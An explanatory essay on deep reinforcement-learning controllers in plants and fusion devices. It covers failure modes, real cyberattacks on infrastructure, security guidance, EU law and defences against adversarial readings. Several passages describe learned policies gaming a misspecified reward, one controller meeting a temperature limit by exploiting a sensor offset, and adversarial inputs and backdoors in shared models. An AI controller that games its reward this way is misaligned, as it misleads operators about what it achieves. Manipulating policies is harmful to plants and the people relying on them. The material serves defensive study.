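In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network in a simulator, then used it to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second. The network held plasma in several configurations, including two separate plasmas at once. The control was impressive, but it isn't comparable to years of service, because the conventional controller formed each plasma before the network took over and an experiment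 in this machine lasts no more than about three seconds.

The network in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had a more limited role. At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, it adjusted the targets for heating power and plasma shape to avoid tearing instabilities, which can end a discharge. The machine's ordinary control system tracked those targets, much as local loops track setpoints in a cooling plant.

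### Conditions missing from the training data

All these controllers can fail without an attacker. A common cause is distribution shift, where conditions in service differ from those in the training data. For example, training data from a mild summer may contain nothing useful for handling a heatwave.

Equipment changes too. Luo and colleagues describe how scale, dirt and corrosion gradually make a chiller less efficient, until someone cleans it and its efficiency jumps. Engineers also made several changes during the trials to the software that turned the AI's decisions into raw commands. After each change, some of the recorded data no longer matched how the plant behaved. Daily retraining helps, but new data accumulate slowly, so most of the records may still come from before the change.

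The training data can have a gap even when the weather and the equipment stay the same. The two sites' old rules were fixed, so many settings hardly varied in the historical records. Suppose a chiller's setpoint was always 44°F. A network can then predict energy use quite accurately from the weather and the cooling demand, without learning how the setpoint affects it. If the controller uses the network to compare 44°F with 48°F, the network predicts almost the same energy use for both.

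Luo and colleagues found that their early networks often ignored the action inputs completely, although the prediction error was low. Prediction error, the usual measure of a good model, therefore failed to reveal that these networks had not learned how the controller's commands affected the system.

The team found the fault by writing tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers wastes energy when demand is around 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts) but saves energy at 800 tons. A test changed only the number of chillers in the input and checked whether the prediction moved in the right direction by about the right amount. Tests of a few dozen such relationships eventually became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

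To pass these tests, the team reduced the network's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, which sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The network still didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then discarded the data collected under the old rules and trained only on data from the AI's more varied operation, though there was only about a tenth as much of it.

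This remedy can conflict with safety, because a controller learns what its actions do by trying them and so knows least about the ones operators never permit. Some experimentation does little harm in a cooling plant, but for a column full of flammable chemicals, a simulator is the obvious alternative.

### The gap between simulator and plant

A policy can safely make mistakes in a simulator that would be dangerous on real equipment, but it learns to control the simulator, including whatever its designers got wrong. Small errors in the simulator's timing can matter more than errors in magnitude. The imaginary plant from earlier, in which *x* grows by 20 per cent a step, shows why.

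Suppose the simulator applies every command immediately, and training finds the same rule as before, *u* = −0.7*x*. In the actual plant, a slow valve delays each command by two steps. Even with accurate sensors, the controller is always correcting the deviation from two steps ago.

| Step | *x* in the simulator | *x* in the plant with the slow valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
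| 5 | 0.03 | −0.53 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.91 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 0.00 | −2.06 |

The plant never stops swinging to about 2 on either side of its target, even though control was near-perfect in the simulator. An engineer who knew about the delay could choose a gentler rule, and training in a simulator that included the delay would probably produce one. The problem arises when nobody thinks to include the delay.

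To deal with the gap between the simulator and the real plasma, Degrave and colleagues varied plasma properties that they could not measure precisely, so that the policy had to work across a range of values. They also used rewards and early termination to keep training away from conditions that the simulator was known to model badly. The second method is useful because it accounts for the simulator's limits, but it only covers those the designers know about.

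The six months of human review at Yokkaichi served a similar purpose, since operators could compare the controller's proposals with the actual column's behaviour. Chemical Processing reports that the algorithm can learn a control strategy in 30 trials. The Yokogawa consultant it interviewed says that the method doesn't depend too heavily on an accurate simulator, but he estimates that a safe deployment takes one to two years.

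### Sensors that are wrong by accident

Before their trials, Luo and colleagues found missing readings, physically impossible values, sensors stuck on one number and sensors whose readings were in different units from the limits they were used to enforce. Automatic checks caught many such faults during operation. The team noticed others only by watching the AI closely, or after the building's control system had switched the AI off.

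Their paper presents the AI's response to one sensor error as a success. The water leaving the plant had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), as measured by a master thermometer. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the master thermometer, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water at 43°F by the master reading. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

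This workaround is sound only if the master thermometer is right. If the chiller's thermometer was accurate instead, the AI had learned to deliver water 2°F too warm while appearing to obey the limit. The workaround also depends on the error staying the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer overnight, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted. Two degrees would hardly matter in a shopping centre, but a controller can learn the same kind of workaround in a system with a smaller margin.

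### Rewards and limits that miss the point

A controller can also fail when every part works as designed, because its reward measures the wrong thing. Suppose one cooling setting uses 100 kilowatt-hours in each of the next two 15-minute periods, while another lets the building warm up slightly and uses 80 in the first and 130 in the second. A controller that minimizes energy use over only the next 15 minutes chooses the second setting and wastes 10 kilowatt-hours, and it might repeat this mistake all day.

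Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such errors systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on rewards that resembled but did not match the true goal, in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a video game. In one traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was average speed. A small network learned to merge sensibly, while a larger one learned to hold its own cars back. This let the other traffic move fast but greatly increased the average journey time.

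More capable policies often scored higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true one, and sometimes the shift was sudden as the network grew. A reward that works well with a weak controller can therefore fail when the controller is upgraded, even if the plant and the reward stay the same.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) proposed a remedy and tested it on some of the same simulated tasks. They start from a trusted policy under which the reward and the true goal are correlated, and penalise the new policy for reaching situations very different from those the trusted policy reaches. The method reduced the harm from bad rewards in their tests. But it needs a decent policy to start from, and it discourages the unfamiliar strategies that made the AI worth using at Yokkaichi.

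Limits on what the controller may do offer some protection if someone can write them down. Facility managers could tell Luo and colleagues whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still describes hard limits as a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control.

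During the cooling trials, the limits sometimes contradicted each other and ruled out every action. That error was easy to find because the AI produced no command and control returned to the old rules. A forgotten limit would be more dangerous, because it would go unnoticed until the controller learned to save energy by crossing it.

### Why a deep network hides these faults

An engineer who suspects a fault in a PID controller has only three coefficients to check. The controller in the cooling trials used ten neural networks together. Each was small by current standards, but the reported layer sizes imply more than 800,000 adjustable weights per network. The fault that made the setpoint seem irrelevant was spread across those weights, so the engineers could detect it only by testing the network with the right inputs.

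Testing can't cover every case either. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, the cooling controller would have about 10 million possible combinations of actions in each of countless situations, before any limits applied. Unlike a linear model, a deep network may behave unpredictably between tested points, and its output may not change at a constant rate beyond them.

A kernel model's formula shows which stored examples most influenced a decision, although its 2,500 terms are too many to take in at a glance. In conditions unlike any of those examples, all the terms shrink towards zero, so an engineer can easily check whether any stored examples are relevant. A deep network outputs a definite number even for unfamiliar inputs, with no such sign.

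The ten networks in the cooling controller were partly a substitute for that sign. They started from different random weights, and the controller treated the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It accepted an action only if the average prediction plus one standard deviation stayed within the limit. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.6°F, it would accept an action if the standard deviation was 0.3°F but reject it at 0.6°F. This precaution is sensible, but all ten networks learned from the same records. If a setpoint never varied in those records, the ten predictions could be close together and all wrong.

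Failures are hard to diagnose for the same reason. When a controller retrains daily in a changing plant, a week of poor performance might come from the new weights, a dirty heat exchanger, a drifting sensor or the weather. To find out whether a change to the model helped, Luo and colleagues would have had to run two versions side by side for a long time, and the trials were too short for that. They could explain why they made each fix, but not how much it contributed.

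### What a clean record shows

Four years without a problem, through four winters, several shutdowns and daily changes in the raw material, is an achievement for an industrial controller. The record rules out frequent failures but is less informative about rare ones. If failures happen independently at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e<sup>−4λ</sup>. That chance is above 5 per cent if λ is below about 0.75, so the record is compatible with an average of one failure every 16 months.

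The true rate may be far lower, and the rule limits probably help to keep it low. But the record covers the whole installation, including the rules, interlocks and operators. If an interlock or an operator corrected a bad command, the correction might never appear in public accounts. Companies also announce successes more readily than abandoned projects, so the published deployments are probably better than average.

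A controller that works reliably in ordinary operation may still be vulnerable to attack, because ordinary operation doesn't test the inputs that an attacker would choose. Suppose a controller has 50 sensors, and a particular pattern of small errors, with each reading slightly too high or too low, would cause a harmful command. There are 2<sup>50</sup> possible patterns, about a million billion. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so chance errors may never produce the harmful pattern. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate it in seconds. The four-legged robot that Shi and colleagues toppled had rarely failed in the field.

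Safeguards designed for accidents would stop some attacks. Fixed limits on commands work whether a bad command comes from a dirty sensor or an intruder. Other safeguards, like a shield, can fail if they rely on the same falsified sensor as the policy. If an intruder made a master thermometer read low, the automatic fallback would not start, and the ten networks might all agree on the wrong action. Gamble and Gao don't say which of Google's checks have separate sensors.

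Nobody appears to have published an attack test on any of these installations. Such a test could be run without touching the plant, by connecting a copy of the controller to the simulator used to train it. Yokogawa has both the controller and the simulator for Yokkaichi.

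## Recorded attacks on industrial plants and the advice of security agencies

Saboteurs have been damaging industrial equipment through its control software for well over a decade. In the best-documented cases, investigators describe attacks on conventional controllers rather than learned ones. The intruders gave the controllers harmful settings, rewrote their programs or disabled them. These cases show which systems attackers reach in practice and what limits the damage from a bad command, though not how easily an attacker could fool a neural network in a working plant.

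The recorded attacks are also weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because few plants use one and attackers have had few chances to target them. An attack on a learned policy might also be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators can find a changed setpoint or a rewritten program, but small false readings can mislead a policy without changing its weights.

### Attacks on readings and on protective equipment

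Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. The worm could spread on USB sticks, so it didn't need an internet connection to reach the plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while playing recordings of normal readings back to the monitoring system, so the operators' screens showed the plant running normally.

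The replay was a cruder version of the false data injection described earlier, and it worked against conventional controllers and human operators. A learned controller that relied on the replayed readings would have had no better information.

Just before midnight on December 17, 2016, attackers opened every circuit breaker at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using, and the outage lasted just over an hour. The attackers then erased data on the station's computers, which left operators unable to monitor the substation, and tried to disable four of the relays that protect its equipment from dangerous currents.

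The security firm Dragos concluded that the blackout was only the first step of the attack. The attackers seem to have expected the operators to restore power quickly, without knowing that the protective relays were off. A surge could then have wrecked equipment and injured engineers. But the messages meant to disable the relays went to the wrong network address, so the relays stayed on.

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now called Triton. The safety system in such a plant is a separate set of computers that shuts down the process if, for example, the pressure gets too high. The intruders gained the ability to reprogram these computers. Their tampering caused a fault that led some of the computers to shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

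Both attacks failed to do lasting damage largely because the attackers made mistakes, which operators can't rely on. The attacks also show a limit of the advice to put an independent safety system behind a learned controller. An intruder may be able to reprogram an interlock if software can change it over a network, a weakness that a spring-loaded relief valve doesn't have.

### Poland, December 2025

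On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They damaged the controllers that connect the farms' substations to the grid operators, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

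The damage stayed small partly because the turbines and solar panels could keep running without the broken link. A learned controller that sends commands from the cloud every few minutes would likewise need local equipment that can keep operating safely when the commands stop.

On the same day, the attackers tried to erase data throughout the network of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. Intruders had been stealing data from that network since at least March, focusing particularly on the industrial automation systems, although CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. Nine months is long enough to collect the operating records an attacker would need to build an imitation of a learned controller.

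An attack on a smaller heat and power plant caused more disruption. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how attackers stopped the plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heating. The attackers entered through a private section of a mobile phone network, where a configuration error allowed any connected device to communicate with any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used this route, but it found that the same error was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

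### Freezers at 50°C

Attackers caused fires in France in October 2026 by changing the settings on ordinary refrigeration controllers. During the night of October 11 to 12, they changed the defrost settings to high temperatures at about 700 food businesses, mostly supermarkets. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) reports heavy losses of goods and at least 15 fires. According to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and one supermarket chain put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day.

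According to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), the attackers also changed the alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff wouldn't notice for hours. The security firm Sekoia had counted about 1,700 refrigeration systems of the affected make in France that anyone could reach from the internet. Roughly half had gone offline by the afternoon of October 12.

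French authorities blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that also uses the name CyberAv3ngers. Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, notes that Iran routinely denies such operations and had not responded by that evening. A second wave in early November, which the French report doesn't cover, hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites of France's national blood service. Blood service staff intervened before the heat could damage any blood products.

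No legitimate defrost cycle should heat a freezer's contents to 50°C for six hours. A fixed limit inside the equipment would probably have prevented the fires, whoever sent the command. The attack supports the claim that software that controls equipment can do more damage than software that only labels things, but it is not evidence about deep networks.

### Water plants and other easy targets

The same group has attacked water utilities. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes how the group moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) adds that the intruders could rewrite control logic and falsify the values shown to operators. They probably used standard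 engineering software, so their traffic could look like authorised work.

Wes (2026), in *[SIGNALS WEEKLY] CyberAv3ngers*, points out that Unit 42's findings don't establish that the intruders caused physical damage. Wes also advises operators not to close an incident just because they have blocked the intruder's way in, since engineers still have to check what program the controller is running.

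That check could be easy for a learned controller whose policy is frozen, because engineers can compare its file with a trusted copy. It could be very hard if the policy retrains every day, since its weights are supposed to change and a difference would not be evidence of tampering. The engineers would have to go back to a model from before the intrusion and discard any training data the intruder might have altered, so they would need to work out when the intrusion began.

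Many smaller attacks needed little skill. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of attacks in Europe and the United States, including these:

| Target | Date | What the attackers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworks in Tureby, Denmark | December 2024 | Water pressure | 450 homes lost their supply; pipes burst the next day |
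| Meat plant near Los Angeles | 2024 | Refrigeration | About 900 kg of meat spoiled; an ammonia leak forced workers to evacuate |
| Public water system in Texas | 2024 | Control settings | Drinking water spilled from storage tanks |
| Two wineries in Spain | Between late 2024 and summer 2026 | Heating and ventilation | Both stopped operating |

The password for the Danish pump controller was 1234. The man in charge of the water supply was locked out of the control panel, and when he reached the pumping station, the pump was running out of control.

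### Why bother to fool a neural network?

These attackers changed a setting, rewrote a program or broke a device, and didn't need subtle false readings to do so. An intruder who can set a freezer to 50°C has no reason to spend weeks calculating which tiny changes to 50 sensor readings would make a neural network do it. If the French supermarkets had used learned controllers, the attackers could have overridden them in the same way.

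This is a serious objection to using research on adversarial attacks to predict what will happen in industrial plants. It has much less force for robots and vehicles in public places, because it assumes that the attacker already controls the plant's network. Sometimes an attacker can reach only a sensor or its surroundings. The experiments with the TurtleBot3 showed that someone may be able to misdirect a warehouse robot by putting a printed patch on the floor, without ever connecting to the robot. A car's cameras and satellite receiver are similarly exposed to anyone nearby.

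This argument is stronger for a fenced plant, where the recorded attackers came in through networks and had little need for physical access to the sensors. Someone who did reach a thermometer could heat it with a lamp, which would mislead an ordinary thermostat as well as a neural network. The neural network adds to the danger only if it reacts badly to errors that a simpler controller would tolerate.

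An attacker may also mislead the policy to hide the attack. A direct command to overheat a freezer leaves a record and may break a fixed limit, whereas a misled policy sends commands that stay within the limits and come from the usual source. For example, small false readings could make a cooling controller start a chiller six extra times a day. The compressor would wear out early, but nothing would break that week, and the log would contain only the controller's own decisions.

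Attackers value concealment. Stuxnet replayed old readings, and the attackers in France changed the alarm thresholds. Neither had to fool a neural network, however, and most recent saboteurs wanted to stay hidden for hours rather than years. According to CERT-FR, the Iranian unit uses online personas to claim some of its attacks publicly. Slow, hidden damage would suit a patient state with one particular target, as at Natanz.

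A learned controller may also come with a cloud connection that the plant didn't have before. An attacker who doesn't already control the plant's network could then get into it through the supplier. The Polish attack through a mobile network shows that a connection installed for convenience can become a way in. This is a good reason to worry about cloud-based control, but it has little to do with deep learning, because a model-predictive controller in the same cloud would create the same opening.

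The objection is weakest when many sites share a model. Suppose 500 buildings run the same model from one supplier. An attacker who wants to change the setpoints directly has to get into each building's system, which was possible in France because so many systems were open to the internet. A backdoor in the supplier's model would reach all 500 buildings, including the well-protected ones, because the operators would install it themselves.

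A malicious update to ordinary software could spread in the same way, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a table of weights as a reviewer can read a change to a program's code. The attacker would still have to make the trigger appear in each building, and some suppliers train a separate model on each site's data. None of the attacks described above worked this way, so the evidence for this danger comes from laboratory results.

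For a conventional plant with controllers open to the internet, the objection is right, and the operator should deal with that exposure before worrying about adversarial readings. Better tools could change that priority by making elaborate attacks easier. Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other agencies about attackers who use AI against industrial controllers. The targets in these cases are conventional, but similar tools might help an intruder build the model of a plant that a subtler attack requires.

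### What the security agencies advise

On December 3, 2025, CISA published joint guidance with partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance has four principles: operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether AI suits the intended use, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. In its own summary, NSA (2025) advises operators to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

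CISA warns that AI makes a control system more complex and can create new points of attack, particularly when it adds a path that outsiders can reach from the internet. The later attacks in Poland and France support the concern about remote access, although neither depended on AI in the plant. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and making sure the operator can switch off its AI features.

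The guidance is more cautious about AI that controls equipment than about AI that advises operators. CISA tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Read strictly, this conflicts with how the best-known learned controllers already work. The controllers at Google's data centres, the Yokkaichi distillation column and the two cooling plants that Luo and colleagues studied all sent commands without waiting for a person to approve each one.

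Having a person approve every command would often be impractical, as Google found with its advisory system. Someone who has to approve a command every five minutes is likely to stop reading them if most are sensible, and the network at the TCV tokamak acted far too fast for anyone to approve its commands.

CISA also suggests a more workable kind of oversight for AI that actively changes control logic, which is to use safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to bring in a person at certain points. The automatic handover to the old rules in the cooling plants was similar, although a falsified reading could prevent the handover.

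Existing installations follow the advice on fallbacks more closely. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and the controllers at Google, Yokkaichi and the cooling plants all had conventional controls or operators to take over. CISA also recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity. Investigators could then distinguish its commands from a person's, but they couldn't tell from the log whether false readings had influenced the AI's commands.

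The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits. Its worked examples cover predictive maintenance, where a model reads data and recommends repairs, so they offer little help to an engineer deciding how much authority to give a policy that moves valves. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants.

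### Can people still run the plant?

A fallback to manual control helps only if the staff can run the plant by hand. In a 2026 survey of nearly 700 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training company, only 15 per cent said they were fully able to sustain critical operations manually for more than 48 hours, and 40 per cent didn't know. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports that the share of organisations with at least one security incident in the past year rose from 22 to 34 per cent, and that the longest shutdown lasted a year.

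The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, argues that keeping essential services running through an attack should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It cites the 15 per cent figure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The report mainly concerns attackers who use AI, but a plant that can run without its computers is also better prepared for an attack on a learned controller.

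The 15 per cent figure leaves out plants that could run manually only in part or for a shorter time, so it doesn't mean that the other 85 per cent would stop. Most failures of a learned controller would also be easier to handle than a switch to manual operation, because the plant could usually return to its conventional automation. Manual operation becomes necessary when an attacker has corrupted the conventional controllers as well, or when nobody can tell which systems to trust.

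In an earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, 56 per cent of respondents had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it. The two figures don't show a decline, because the earlier one measures how many had practised a plan, not how many could keep it up for more than two days.

A learned controller could make manual operation harder over time as operators lose practice. If the operators at Yokkaichi had to go back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, they would make 192 rounds of adjustments in 48 hours, possibly after years without doing the job regularly. CISA warns about this loss of skill, and SANS recommends testing recovery plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

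Practising recovery seems to help. Among organisations that test their recovery plans at least annually and include industrial systems in them, 46 per cent could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. Some of that difference may reflect better funding. To prepare for a trap like the one the Kyiv attackers set, operators should also practise checking that the protective equipment works before they restore power.

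John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was good but 15 or 20 years late. Many plants depend on old equipment that they can't easily replace or even disconnect from the rest of the network. A company that adds a learned controller to such a plant inherits these weaknesses, however well it has protected the model.

### Legal duties in the European Union

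The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will be binding, unlike the joint guidance. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also gives this classification to AI safety components in products that need outside approval under EU safety law. The original text included some machinery in this category.

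Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, protect the systems against attack and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. The Act mentions poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. These closely resemble the attacks that researchers have tested on learned policies.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

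The duties may not cover every learned controller that could do damage. The Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure would endanger people or property, which could include a policy that runs a chemical process. For infrastructure, however, its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect a facility but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A policy that runs water pumps to save electricity might therefore fall outside the rules, even though an attacker could do more harm through the pumps than through the monitor.

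The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, whether that system is a neural network or a PID controller.

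## Tests of defences

The EU's machinery rules will soon require manufacturers to build control systems that withstand foreseeable attacks. For a learned controller, that means finding defences that still work against adaptive attackers, who know about the defence. Defensive distillation trains a second network to copy a smoothed version of a first network's output probabilities. This makes simple attacks fail, but Wu and colleagues report that more advanced techniques can get round it. Testing a defence only against attacks designed for an undefended policy doesn't show that it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

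### Training a policy to resist

Early attempts to defend policies by including attacked readings in their training were disappointing. Zhang and colleagues cite one that raised a Pong policy's score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to 21. In their own tests, such training often made learning unstable or did little against strong attacks.

In 2020 they proposed penalising the policy for reacting too strongly to small changes in its readings. Training then minimises

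$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\bigr)$$

averaged over the states the policy visits. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false reading can cause, and λ sets how much this counts. If the policy sets one valve, and its random variation has a fixed standard deviation σ, the penalty is the squared shift in the average command divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.1, a false reading that moves the average command from 0.50 to 0.60 costs 0.5, while one that moves it to 0.52 costs only 0.02. Training therefore removes the most abrupt reactions first.

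Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty noticeably improved performance in several tasks even when there was no attacker. But a heavy penalty could make a policy less likely to react abruptly when it needs to, such as when a car's distance reading suddenly drops.

Andam and colleagues ran the hardest recent test of this method, training 2,328 attackers against each defended policy with three attack methods. Earlier studies had used a few hundred at most. The attackers were adaptive, meaning that each was trained against the policy it would attack. The policies controlled three simulated bodies and were rewarded mainly for moving them forward. The table shows scores for the 2020 penalty and for whichever of three newer methods did best under attack. "Attacked" is the lowest score under any of the three attack methods.

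| Simulated body | Largest change per reading | 2020 penalty, normal | 2020 penalty, attacked | Best newer method, normal | Best newer method, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.15 | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The 2020 penalty worked fairly well on the runner but failed almost completely on the walker. The newer methods keep the penalty but adjust λ during training. A developer sets a tolerance for loss under attack, such as 20 per cent of the normal score. The program raises λ when the estimated loss exceeds that level and lowers it when the loss falls below it. Setting a lower tolerance can make the system less robust. On the runner, one of these methods scored 4,680 under one type of attack with a 20 per cent tolerance,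 but only 888 with a 10 per cent tolerance.

The results are a large improvement, but the best policy for the hopper still lost 43 per cent of its score under attack. Its normal score was about a quarter below that of the policy with the 2020 penalty. The comparison has no undefended policy, so it is unclear how much the defence lowers the normal score overall. Andam and colleagues trained many policies with each method and reported the one that did best under attack, so a developer who trains only one may get a worse result.

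Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, alternates between training an attacker against the current policy and training the policy against that attacker. They developed it after finding that a learned attacker could further reduce the reward of policies trained with their own penalty. This training can correct bad decisions that a smoother network would still make, such as choosing a route so close to a trap that a small position error would lead into it. Networks with a memory of past readings did better still, probably because a single false reading has less influence when it contradicts earlier ones.

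*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that the method needs twice as many interactions with the environment, because the attacker has to train too. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while weak ones add little robustness. For a similar reason, the team that retrained the four-legged walking robot limited its learned attacker to 5 per cent of the training.

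Developers can also train policies against altered commands. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) did this with Lunar Lander, the simulated landing task described earlier, in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*. They tested two ways of limiting the total change to the two engine commands. One tends to concentrate the change in a single engine, and the other spreads it over both. Scores above 2.5 mean a clean landing, and scores below 1 mean the craft crashed or flew away.

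| Limit on the attack | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, attacked | Trained policy, no attack | Trained policy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Spread out | 2.21 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Both trained policies did better under attack than without one, which suggests that they had adapted to the interference. In adapting, the second policy lost about a fifth of its normal score. The attacker could use the defended policy's weights, but chose each change by the same step-by-step method as in training. Tan and colleagues didn't test an attacker that plans several steps ahead, although such an attacker had done more damage to an undefended lander on a small budget.

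All these methods prepare a policy for changes of a limited size. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a recent method that requires this limit, or an upper bound on it, during training. The paper explicitly excludes larger changes that alter the content of an image. A smooth policy also remains vulnerable to false data that follow the plant's own motion, which defeated even the simple rule in the imaginary plant.

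### Guarantees against every attacker within a limit

Tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Certification methods instead calculate the worst that any attacker could do within a stated limit. If the calculation is right, it covers adaptive attackers too.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews the main approaches. One of them, CARRL, uses interval bounds. It replaces each reading with the range of values that the true reading could have, then passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. This gives a range for the estimated value of each action, and CARRL picks the action with the highest minimum.

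Suppose a controller estimates that starting a second chiller is worth 8 and leaving it off is worth 6.5. Allowing for false readings, the estimates range from 4 to 10 for starting it and from 6 to 7 for leaving it off. An ordinary controller would start the chiller, but CARRL leaves it off because the lowest estimate for that choice is 6, compared with 4 for starting it. If nobody has tampered with the readings, CARRL's choice is worth an estimated 1.5 less. The guaranteed minimum of 6 applies only to the network's estimates, which may be wrong even when the readings are right.

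The ranges tend to become too wide in large networks. Suppose two units in a layer both output the reading *x*, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if *x* can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a calculation that treats the units separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better methods, including the linear approximations in CARRL, track some of these connections. The excess still tends to build up over many layers, until the ranges for different actions overlap so much that the guarantee is useless.

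Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. The controller adds random noise to its readings before the policy uses them. The noisy readings with and without a small false change are then hard to tell apart, which limits how much the attacker can change the probability of any outcome.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) contains a theorem that turns this into a guaranteed minimum return. Suppose returns are never negative, and a fraction *p* of noisy runs without an attack earn at least *C*. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's total change over the run is at most τ, then

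$$\text{average return under attack} \;\ge\; C\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if 99 per cent of runs earn at least 100 and σ is 0.1, the guarantee falls quickly as the attacker's budget grows:

| Total change τ | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 25 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a long run uses up the budget quickly. A cooling controller that reads 50 sensors every five minutes receives 14,400 readings a day. If an attacker changes each of them by the same amount, the total is 120 times that amount. A guarantee for τ = 0.1 covers changes of only about 0.0008 per reading over a day. The attacks on simulated robots described earlier often used changes of 0.05, which would make the day's total 6 and the guarantee practically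 zero.

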